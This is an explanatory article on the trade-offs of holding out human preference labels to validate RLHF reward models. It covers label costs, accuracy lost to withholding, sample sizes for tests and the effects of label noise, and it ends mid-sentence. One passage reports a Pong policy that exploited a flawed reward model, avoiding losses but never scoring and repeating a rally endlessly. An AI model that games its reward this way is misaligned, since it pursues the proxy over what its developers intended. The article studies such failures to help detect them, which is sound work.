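# Holding out human feedback to validate a reward model: what it costs and what it buys

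## Reward models, held-out labels and the decision to be made

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour or text, and its score stands in for a person's approval. Developers use one when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, as with a helpful answer or a convincing backflip. They then train a second system, the policy, to earn high scores over far more attempts than any person could review. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots. It has since become a standard stage in training language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude.

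The judgements are usually comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, or of two video clips a second or two long. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Each choice is one preference label, and each label costs money. A developer who has bought a few thousand labels can train the model on all of them, or hold some back to test whether the model predicts them. The held-out labels contribute nothing to training, but without them the developer mostly knows how well the model reproduces the labels it was trained on.

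### From a choice to a score

The comparisons contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the human prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)], where d = r(A) − r(B).

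The probability depends only on the difference d between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who wins. In their experiments, the score of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. For a language model, the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) call the Bradley-Terry model common and successful in this role. They also point out that it began as a model of game matches, and that it is unclear why it should suit texts when annotators compare so few of the possible pairs.

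To fit the scores, the training procedure minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's actual choice. Over the whole set it is

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A) ].

Here μ is 1 for the output the human chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each if the human judged them tied. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that a person could not compare.

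For example, if the model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, d is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the human prefers A is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the human chose A and 1.70 if the human chose B. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, and less expected choices have a stronger effect. If the human chose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart (the slope of the loss is 0.18). If the human chose B, it moves them closer together, with an effect four and a half times as strong (0.82).

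That last property is a problem when the person pressed the wrong key. If the model is confident about a pair, with d equal to 8, a wrong label adds 8 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, so no single label can add more than 3.0 to the loss.

### Overfitting and the three kinds of label

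The training loss can also fall for a bad reason. Suppose the answer that the annotator preferred happened to contain a bulleted list. A large network can latch on to the list, push d from 1.5 to 6, and bring the loss on that pair down from 0.20 to 0.002, without having picked up anything about why the annotator liked the answer. Overfitting is this process on a large scale: the model fits the accidents of its training labels, and its predictions on new comparisons get worse while its fit to the old ones improves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report something close to the example from their early experiments. When they mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn from text format alone. (They treat the observation as preliminary.)

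The standard protection is to divide the labels into three sets. The developer fits the model's parameters to the comparisons in the training set. The validation set is kept out of that fitting, and the developer uses it, often many times, to tune training, decide when to stop or choose between models. The test set is kept out of both steps and used only once, to report the quality of the chosen model.

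The test set has to be separate from the validation set because the chosen reward model's validation score tends to overstate its accuracy. If ten reward models are each right on 70% of new pairs and their errors are independent, the highest scorer on the same 200 validation labels will on average score about 75%, with the extra five points due to luck.

The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons on which the model gives the human's choice the higher score. Guessing yields 50%, and no model should be expected to reach 100%, because people disagree with each other. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two annotators who judged the same 50 pairs of answers agreed on 80% of them for general helpfulness and on 60% for summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls 68 to 75% good for a reward model and cautions that a higher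 figure may mean the model has learned the annotators' quirks.

### What held-out labels are for

Held-out labels do three jobs, and a developer can find a substitute for some of them more easily than for others.

The most basic use of held-out labels is to tune the training and decide when to stop it. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors for each task and kept a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, out of the training of each. To limit overfitting, they penalized large parameter values, adjusting the penalty's strength to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. But a fixed rule can replace much of this tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a single pass through the training labels, on the ground that reward models overfit extremely fast, and Liu and colleagues also trained for one pass. Such a rule relies on other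 people's validation results, so it works to the extent that the new data resemble theirs.

A developer choosing among several network sizes, data mixtures or saved copies from one training run needs to know which model is best, but not how good it is. Liu and colleagues trained on labels from AI systems and picked the saved copy with the highest accuracy on labels that humans had verified. Public benchmarks are a free alternative, but not a very reliable one. The same team compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven other benchmarks did not consistently improve. Some methods instead rank candidates by reusing the training labels.

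Without held-out labels, it is harder to judge whether the chosen reward model is fit to use. A ranking of five candidates will not show whether the best one is still too poor to train a policy against. A fixed training rule does not measure the model's quality. Reward models that agree with each other may share a mistake they all learned from the same labels, and a public benchmark tests the model on other people's prompts.

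An AI judge could supply cheap test labels in any quantity. As a rule of thumb, though, human preference data has much noise and little bias, and synthetic data the reverse, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A larger test set averages out noise but does not reduce bias. When Liu and colleagues had AI systems relabel their human-verified pairs, the unaided systems matched the humans on 75% of the objective pairs and 63% of the subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled examples, the match rose to 93% and 84%. AI labels can therefore come close to human labels, but human labels were needed to measure the agreement.

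Liu and colleagues also kept a separate human-labelled set, which they used only as a sanity check after each round of data collection. This was useful because they had already used their main human-verified set to help pick the models and decide which new pairs to label, so it was no longer an impartial test. Even an untouched test set has limits. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the developer ultimately wants a good policy.

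### What a comparison costs

The 2017 experiments show how few labels there may be to divide between training and validation. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The average comparison took a contractor 3 to 5 seconds, so 700 took 35 to 58 minutes. They estimated that 5,000 labels required about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Labelling therefore cost more than computing, even though each label only required comparing two short clips.

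Comparing two long answers from a language model takes time. Annotators for Liu and colleagues spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, sometimes using a search engine or another AI system to check facts, and the team estimated the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The paper's own authors did part of this work unpaid. Banerjee and colleagues divided the crowdworker bill for a 2022 data collection by the number of samples and got $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, which covers only the annotators' labour. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, and in some cases above $10 per prompt, compared with less than $0.01 for an AI label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* assumes three annotators for every pair and $2 to $5 per comparison. The last column of the table gives the totals at these prices.

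| Source | Price of one comparison | Price of 1,000 held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari clips | about $0.007 | about $7 |
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | $100–700 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30–1.55 | $1,300–1,550 |
| Lambert | about $1, at times above $10 | $1,000 to more than $10,000 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | $2–5 | $2,000–5,000 |

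Labels probably still cost more than computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for that year's leading models. The estimate is rough because it is based on the revenues of labelling companies, which sell many things besides comparisons, and it leaves out the computing used for research before the final run.

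If a developer can buy more labels at will, holding out 1,000 comparisons costs at most the price of 1,000 replacements. But the supply is often limited. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a test set of 2,000 took most of a week. Lambert describes a smaller commercial contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks, and adds that vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Developers also can't easily stockpile labels, because the most useful comparisons are between outputs of the model currently in training.

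### Two ways to spend the labels

The first argument for training on all the labels is that holding some out will probably make the reward model, which is what the developer is paying for, somewhat worse. Holding out a fifth of 700 comparisons, for example, removes 140 and leaves 560 for training. Banerjee and colleagues found that human data was still improving their language models at their largest budget for it, about $13,000 for 10,000 comparisons. Their method trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so this evidence is indirect. A small pool also yields a small held-out set, which gives an uncertain estimate of accuracy. And measuring accuracy is useful only if some result would change what the team does next. A team with one candidate model, a fixed training recipe and a deadline may well use the model whether its accuracy is 66% or 72%, and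 for that team the 140 labels are more useful in training.

The argument for holding some labels back is that the policy will pursue the reward model's score through millions of mostly unwatched training steps, turning the model's errors into behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor for the game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Held-out labels from that early period might have missed the fault, which is a reason to choose them with care. The labels can also be bad. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used collection of human preferences produced clearly worse models than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. They could see the difference because they evaluated every model for a given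 task on the same 2,048 held-out examples. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of a vendor's early batches because of poor quality. A developer who has trained on every label has little besides the training loss with which to detect such problems, and a large network can reduce that loss on bad labels as well as good ones. The developer may therefore learn of the problem only when the policy misbehaves.

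## What the reward model loses when labels are withheld

A developer who holds out 20% of the comparisons loses 20% of the training data, but usually much less than 20% of the benefit. A reward model learns the broad differences between good and bad outputs from the first comparisons, and many later ones repeat what it has already learned. The learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training labels, therefore usually rises steeply and then flattens. The accuracy lost by withholding labels is the difference between the curve's height at the full number of labels and its height at the reduced number.

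### The cost of a split in accuracy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on the validation set by about 1.1 percentage points.

If every doubling adds the same 1.1 points, accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of labels n:

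accuracy(n) = a + 1.1 × log2(n),

where a is a constant that depends on the model and the task. Withholding a share v of the labels leaves n(1 − v) for training. Subtracting the accuracy at n(1 − v) from the accuracy at n removes both a and n, which leaves

points lost = 1.1 × log2(1 / (1 − v)).

| Share withheld | Doublings of data lost | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
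| 20% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 37% (the 1/e of Christiano and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The loss depends on the fraction of labels held out, not the size of the pool, so holding out 20% lowers accuracy by 0.35 points with either 16,000 or 64,000 labels. But a test's precision depends on how many labels it contains, so a developer is more likely to want a fixed number, say 1,000. Holding out 1,000 labels lowers accuracy by 0.10 points with a pool of 16,000 and by 0.025 points with a pool of 64,000. A large project can therefore have a good test set and lose almost no accuracy.

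Withholding a fifth of the labels lowers accuracy by about 0.35 points, a difference that even a test set of several thousand comparisons could not reliably detect. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 points in the same experiments, so a model about 15% larger would make up for the loss. A developer can also retrain the chosen model on all the labels once validation is over.

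The figure of 1.1 comes from one task and an unusually careful labelling effort. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout. On a sample of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

When labels are worse, adding more of them can fail to improve the reward model at all. Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version of their dataset, with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model they had trained on their seed data. When they added only pairs that had passed their checks, the scores kept rising. In one training run, a model with 8 billion parameters overtook the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, after about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the pool.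 These scores are averages over public benchmarks, so they can't be used to update the 1.1. They do suggest that withholding pairs from an uncurated pool barely hurts the reward model, although test labels from that pool would be as unreliable as the training labels.

A developer can measure how accuracy changes with the number of training labels by training models on subsets of their own data. This takes extra computing but no labels beyond a held-out set for scoring. Suppose a team with 4,000 training labels trains one model on 1,000 of them, one on 2,000 and one on all 4,000, and the three score 62%, 66% and 68% on the same held-out set. The last doubling added 2 points. Withholding another fifth of the training labels would undo about 0.32 of a doubling, so it would lower accuracy by roughly 2 × 0.32, or 0.6 points.

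### When there are only a few hundred labels

The formula should not be extended to small label sets. Stiennon and colleagues' smallest training set had 8,000 comparisons, and a set of 700 is three and a half halvings below that. If the formula held all the way down, a model that reached 70% accuracy with 8,000 labels would still reach 56% with a single label, which is absurd. Their reward models also began as language models that could already write summaries, whereas the reward models in the Atari experiments had to learn to interpret the screen from scratch.

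With so few labels, the choice of which ones to withhold also matters more. If only three of 700 comparisons show the robot falling over, a random 20% split has about an even chance of removing at least one of them from training.

The main experiments at this scale measured the policy's performance, not the reward model's accuracy. Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks with 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. A program produced these labels by checking which clip had earned more of the task's true reward, so they contained no mistakes. They compared these policies with ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives the true reward directly.

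With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Losing half of the 1,400 labels therefore made only a modest difference. The paper shows the 350-label results only as curves, with no summary number. Human labels were generally somewhat less efficient than synthetic ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task, so 700 human comparisons might be only as useful as 350 synthetic ones.

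These totals include the validation labels. Each reward network trained on about 63% of the comparisons, or roughly 440 out of 700. The experiments show that a policy can do well despite a large split, but the paper reports no run without one to show how much better the policy would have done.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues reduced the number of labels more systematically. Their full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest at a falling rate during training. They compared it with schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels on nine Atari games, mostly with synthetic labels, and recorded the game score after 50 million steps. They too held out a fraction 1/e of the labels, but trained only one reward model per run. About 4,300 of the 6,800 labels trained that model, and the other 2,500 were used only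 to control overfitting. At the team's assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would need more than three hours to produce those 2,500.

The table gives their scores for six games in runs without human demonstrations, next to the corresponding scores from the 2017 experiments, which trained the policy with a different algorithm.

| Game | Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 labels | 3,400 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 5,500 labels | 3,300 labels |
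|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

In the 2018 experiments, halving the labels lowered the score in three games, raised it in two and left Pong unchanged. In the 2017 experiments, cutting the labels by 40% made a difference in only two games, but in Q*bert it lowered the score by more than half. Some of these differences are due to luck. The Breakout score depends heavily on whether the policy happens to learn to tunnel behind the wall, so the fall from 100 to 40 may have little to do with the quality of the reward model.

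The value of extra labels also depended on what else the policy had to learn from. In Hero, more labels helped a policy that had started by imitating human demonstrations, but not one trained without demonstrations. The pattern was similar in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone produced no progress. In Pong, very few synthetic labels were enough, but with human labels the score improved significantly as more were added.

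These results put a rough limit on how much the split could have hurt the reward model. Without it, the model would have had 58% more training labels, which is about two thirds of a doubling. The split probably did no harm in a game like Pong, where doubling the synthetic labels changed nothing, but it may have done a good deal of harm in games where more labels help a lot. A developer will not usually know in advance how much more labels would help on a new task.

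### Getting training labels from elsewhere

Withholding labels hurts the reward model less if the developer can train it mostly on something other than scarce human comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues got extra labels from recordings of a human expert playing the games. They paired clips from the policy's early attempts with clips of the expert and automatically labeled the expert's clip as better. The first 500 comparisons yielded 1,000 more this way. The extra labels improved the game score in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but lowered it in Breakout, where the expert had played badly.

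For language models, an AI system can label the training pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used GPT-4o to label a whole dataset and reserved human effort for the pairs it had probably got wrong. To find them, they trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, scored the same pairs with it, and subtracted the score of the answer GPT-4o had rejected from the score of the one it had preferred. A large positive difference meant that the label fitted the general pattern, while a small or negative one suggested a mistake.

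The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative differences and sends those with the next lowest to human annotators. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, and repeats the cycle. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

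Xu and colleagues also tried adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. On HH-RLHF, the targeted labels improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as the random ones. This implies that adding about 9,700 random human labels to a training set that GPT-4o had already labelled raised accuracy by only about one point. A representative test set also needs a random sample, so the developer in a project like this one could have kept thousands of human labels for testing and lost very little accuracy.

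The high accuracy figures should be discounted because the "human" answers were existing labels from the two datasets, many of which Xu and colleagues had altered. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data. They used the altered labels as the ground truth for all the experiments. These labels still partly reflected human judgement, but changing them to match one reward model probably made them easier for another to predict.

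The team defended the change by training a language model on each version of the HH-RLHF labels. The model trained on the altered labels beat a baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, while the model trained on the originals beat the same baseline in 51.0%. But another AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged those comparisons. The first reward model's validation labels also came from GPT-4o, so they could reveal overfitting to GPT-4o's labels but not whether those labels were right. The method checks this only by asking people about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those that look easiest. This would show whether GPT-4o had badly misunderstood the task, but would not expose subtler errors.

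Liu and colleagues measured the reward model against unaltered human judgements, but also used those judgements to guide the labelling. For each human-verified pair that the reward model misjudged, AI systems labelled up to eight similar pairs for training. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and a second stage without any human labelling brought the total to 26 million.

To see which part of this mattered, the team repeated the first round in several versions and compared average benchmark scores. Labelling by AI systems alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, whereas human curation raised it by 2.3. When the AI systems were shown similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI labelling alone. Most of the training labels can therefore come from AI systems, but in this project those labels helped little without some human labels to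 guide them.

The quality of the human work also made a large difference. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With written guidance for each pair, the score reached 72.1, and when they could also use search engines and AI assistants, it reached 74.2. The annotators worked on different pairs in each condition, and the choice of pairs alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain is doubtful. The 3.2-point gain is well outside that range and suggests that better labelling can make up for many withheld labels.

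### Weighting a noisy set with a trusted one

A small set of trusted labels can also determine how much each label in a large, noisy set counts in training. In the simplest version, each noisy pair is either kept or dropped. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on their human-verified pairs alone. They kept a noisy pair if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the AI judges or their best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without any new labelling. The team then tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back. With these extra pairs, the average benchmark score of their largest Llama-based model rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

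Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the trusted labels themselves. They repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out the AI labels that looked doubtful. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labelling on HH-RLHF raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, because the many wrong AI labels drowned out the corrections. With both steps it reached 87.7%. (These runs started from the labels of a weaker system, GPT-4o mini.)

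In both cases the trusted labels have influenced training, so they can no longer provide an unbiased test. A developer with 2,000 trusted labels who wants to use them for both weighting and a final test has to split them first.

### Enlarging a small training set

When even AI labels are too expensive, a developer can make new training pairs from existing ones. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, did this without writing any new text. They used embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent each answer inside a language model. They trained a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each embedding into a much shorter list and then reconstruct it. By adding a little random noise to the short lists before expanding them, they produced slightly different embeddings, which they used as additional good and bad answers. They then trained a small reward model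 on the original and synthetic embeddings together.

The experiments started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and enlarged the training set up to eight times. Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and the test measured the average score of its choices.

| Training data | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pairs | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Enlarged 2 times | 1.86 | 1.25 |
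| Enlarged 4 times | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| Enlarged 8 times | 2.20 | 1.48 |

Adding noise directly to the full embeddings brought almost no improvement, so the compression step seems to matter. The method is also fast. Enlarging the HH-RLHF set eightfold and training on it took 0.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.2 hours for generating and labelling new text.

With only 100 original pairs and no synthetic ones, the reward model scored 0.68. If this result and the 1.43 for 1,000 pairs are on the same curve, as they appear to be, each doubling of the data added about 0.23. Holding out 200 of the 1,000 pairs would then lower the score by roughly 0.07, compared with the 0.51 gained by enlarging the set fourfold.

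However, this measurement used no human labels. It treated scores from another reward model, from the Skywork series, as the truth. If the two reward models share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the test would count that bias as an improvement. Tao and colleagues also compared two language models that they had trained on answers chosen by different reward models. The one that relied on their method beat the one that relied on synthetic text in 61% of contests, but GPT-4 judged them.

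Synthetic pairs can also inherit labelling errors. The team proved that a synthetic pair approximately preserves the order of the pair it came from, so if a person labelled the original wrongly, the error can carry over. Human test labels could show whether the enlarged set has amplified such mistakes. The developer has to set these labels aside before generating synthetic pairs, because near-copies of the test pairs in the training data would make the reward model look better than it is.

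## How many held-out labels a useful measurement needs

Smaller differences take more held-out labels to detect. A hundred labels are enough to show that a reward model is little better than guessing. Telling a good reward model from a slightly better one can take thousands, depending on how often the two disagree and how reliable the labels are.

### The precision of a single accuracy figure

Suppose a reward model ranks the human's choice higher on a share p of all the comparisons it could ever meet. On one randomly drawn comparison it scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). Held-out accuracy is the average of n such results. If the comparisons are independent, the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

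standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table applies this to a model with a true accuracy of 70%. The last column is 1.96 standard errors. A range extending that far on either side of the measured accuracy will contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

| Held-out labels | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | ±9.0 |
| 400 | 2.3 | ±4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
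| 2,000 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A team that measures 70% on 100 labels can rule out guessing, but the true figure could be anywhere from 61% to 79%. It could fall below, within or above the 68 to 75% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls good.

These margins are somewhat too narrow. Pairs that share a prompt provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. The formula also accounts only for chance in which pairs landed in the test set. Retraining the reward model from a different random starting point would produce a slightly different accuracy, and measuring that variation requires testing more than one trained model.

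### Comparing two reward models on the same pairs

A developer choosing between two reward models needs to know the difference between their accuracies, and can measure it more precisely than either accuracy alone by testing both models on the same pairs. This removes most of the random error from the comparison, because an unusually hard pair lowers both accuracies.

When both models rank a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair has no effect on the measured difference in their accuracy. Let d be the share of pairs on which the models disagree and δ the true difference in accuracy. With n labels, the standard error of the measured difference is √((d − δ²)/n), or roughly √(d/n). If d is 10% and n is 1,000, the standard error is 1.0 point. Testing each model on its own set of 1,000 labels would give a standard error of 2.0 points.

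To plan a test, a developer also has to decide how often it should succeed. By convention, a test calls a difference real if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, and planners aim for 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference four times out of five. The true difference must then be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power), which gives

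labels needed = 7.85 × d / δ².

For a difference of 2 points and disagreement on 10% of pairs, this comes to about 1,960 labels. The models would disagree on 196 of those pairs. The better one would be right on about 118 of the 196, and the other on 78. With separate test sets, the developer would need about 8,200 labels for each model.

| Models disagree on | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
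|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 7,850 | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% of pairs | 15,700 | 3,930 | 1,740 | 630 |
| 30% of pairs | 23,550 | 5,890 | 2,620 | 940 |

Finding out where two models disagree takes no human labels. A team with plenty of unlabelled pairs can run both models on 1,960 of them and pay annotators to label only the 196 on which the models disagree. This shows which model is better just as well as labelling all 1,960 would, at a tenth of the price. However, the 196 labels don't measure either model's overall accuracy, and they are of little use for comparing a third model, which would disagree with the first two on different pairs.

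### Errors in the test labels

So far the human labels have counted as correct. Suppose instead that a share η of them is wrong, at random. A model then gets credit when it is right and the label is right, but also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

With 20% of labels wrong, a model that is actually right 85% of the time scores 71%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, and a perfect model scores 80%. The gap between the first two shrinks from 5 points to 3, because noise multiplies every difference in accuracy by (1 − 2η), where η is the share of wrong labels. The share of pairs on which the two models disagree stays the same, since it doesn't depend on the labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 when η is 0.2, so the requirement rises from 1,960 labels to about 5,450.

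A developer cannot observe η directly but can estimate it from how often two people agree when they label the same pairs. If each is wrong at the rate η, independently of the other, they agree with probability a = (1 − η)² + η². Then (1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1, so the factor is 1/(2a − 1). Banerjee and colleagues found 80% agreement for general helpfulness and 60% for summaries, each measured on only 50 pairs. These rates imply 1.7 times and five times as many labels, respectively. The 73% agreement among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project implies 2.2 times as many.

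The real factor may be higher. People make more mistakes on close pairs, and two reasonable reward models will probably disagree on close pairs too. Comparing the models therefore depends on the error rate for the pairs they disagree on, which could be well above the average. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that the annotators share.

Some teams buy three labels for each pair and take the majority. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the factor falls from 2.8 to 1.6. But because each pair needs three labels, the total number of labels rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times the noise-free number. For a test set, it is cheaper to label more pairs once each, as long as there are enough pairs. It is still worth labeling a few hundred pairs twice to estimate a.

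### A fault that most test sets would miss

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied how easily wrong labels can enter a dataset and how little they affect held-out accuracy. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of the 20, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. This suggests that many of the original choices were weakly held, though it does not prove that they were wrong.

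Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels, and tested them on the dataset's 8,552 held-out pairs, whose labels were unchanged. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. With 10% reversed, the model changed its ranking on 11.3% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell much less because nearly as many rankings went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

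A developer needs about 11,000 held-out labels for 80% power to detect this damage, according to the paired formula with d at 11.3% and δ at 0.9 points. Smaller sets would be more likely to miss it.

| Held-out labels | Chance of detecting the 0.9-point loss |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 47% |
| 8,552 | 70% |
| 11,000 | 80% |

Wu compared clean and corrupted models from different random starting points using McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results. On the 8,552 pairs, the test detected the 10% corruption in 64% of the 25 comparisons, close to the 70% the calculation predicted. It detected the 20% corruption every time. About 800 labels should be enough to detect the 30% corruption, which changed 20.4% of the rankings.

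These tests need a reward model trained on clean labels for comparison, and a developer with a bad batch does not have one. But the developer would normally draw the held-out labels from the same batch, so 10% of those would be wrong as well. If a model would have scored 66% with clean labels, training on the corrupted ones lowers its score to 65.1%, and the errors in the held-out labels lower the measured score to 62.1%. A 3.9-point fall from one batch to the next is much easier to detect than a 0.9-point fall, but it still takes about 2,300 held-out labels per batch when the batches contain different pairs. The developer would learn that the batch was bad but not how much it had hurt the model.

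It is not clear how much harm the 0.9 points represent. Wu emphasises that reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for a small model, and reversing 33% did so for a larger one. But Bradley-Terry training should produce a smaller gap from less consistent labels, even if the ranking of every pair stays the same. Selection among answers gives more direct evidence. When corrupted reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%, while the models' own scores kept climbing. The quality scores in that test came from the uncorrupted reward model, so they too measure distance from another reward model, not from human opinion.

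Random reversal may also be too mild a test. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed 40% of its rankings, about twice as many as with random reversal. Wu also estimates that 10 to 15% of HH-RLHF's original labels are wrong, based on researchers and annotators agreeing on about 63% of pairs. If both groups err independently and equally often, 63% agreement implies an error rate closer to 25%.

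### Stretching human labels with an AI judge

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a dilemma for developers who use an AI judge to get cheap test labels. The small human-labelled set gives an estimate with high variance, and the large judge-labelled set gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few gold-standard measurements and many machine predictions.

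Applied to a reward model, the method has three inputs. The developer measures how often the reward model agrees with the judge on a large set of N pairs. On a smaller random set of n pairs that humans have also labelled, the developer measures its agreement with the judge and its agreement with the humans. Then

estimated accuracy = agreement with judge (N pairs) − [agreement with judge (n pairs) − agreement with humans (n pairs)].

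For example, suppose the reward model agrees with the judge on 74% of 20,000 pairs. On 1,000 human-labelled pairs, it agrees with the judge on 75% and with the humans on 70%. The judge's labels therefore overstate agreement by 5 points on those pairs, and subtracting this from 74% gives an estimate of 69%. Because the human-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population, the overstatement on them is, in expectation, the same as in the whole population. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the judge has not learned from those 1,000 labels.

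A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its standard error as

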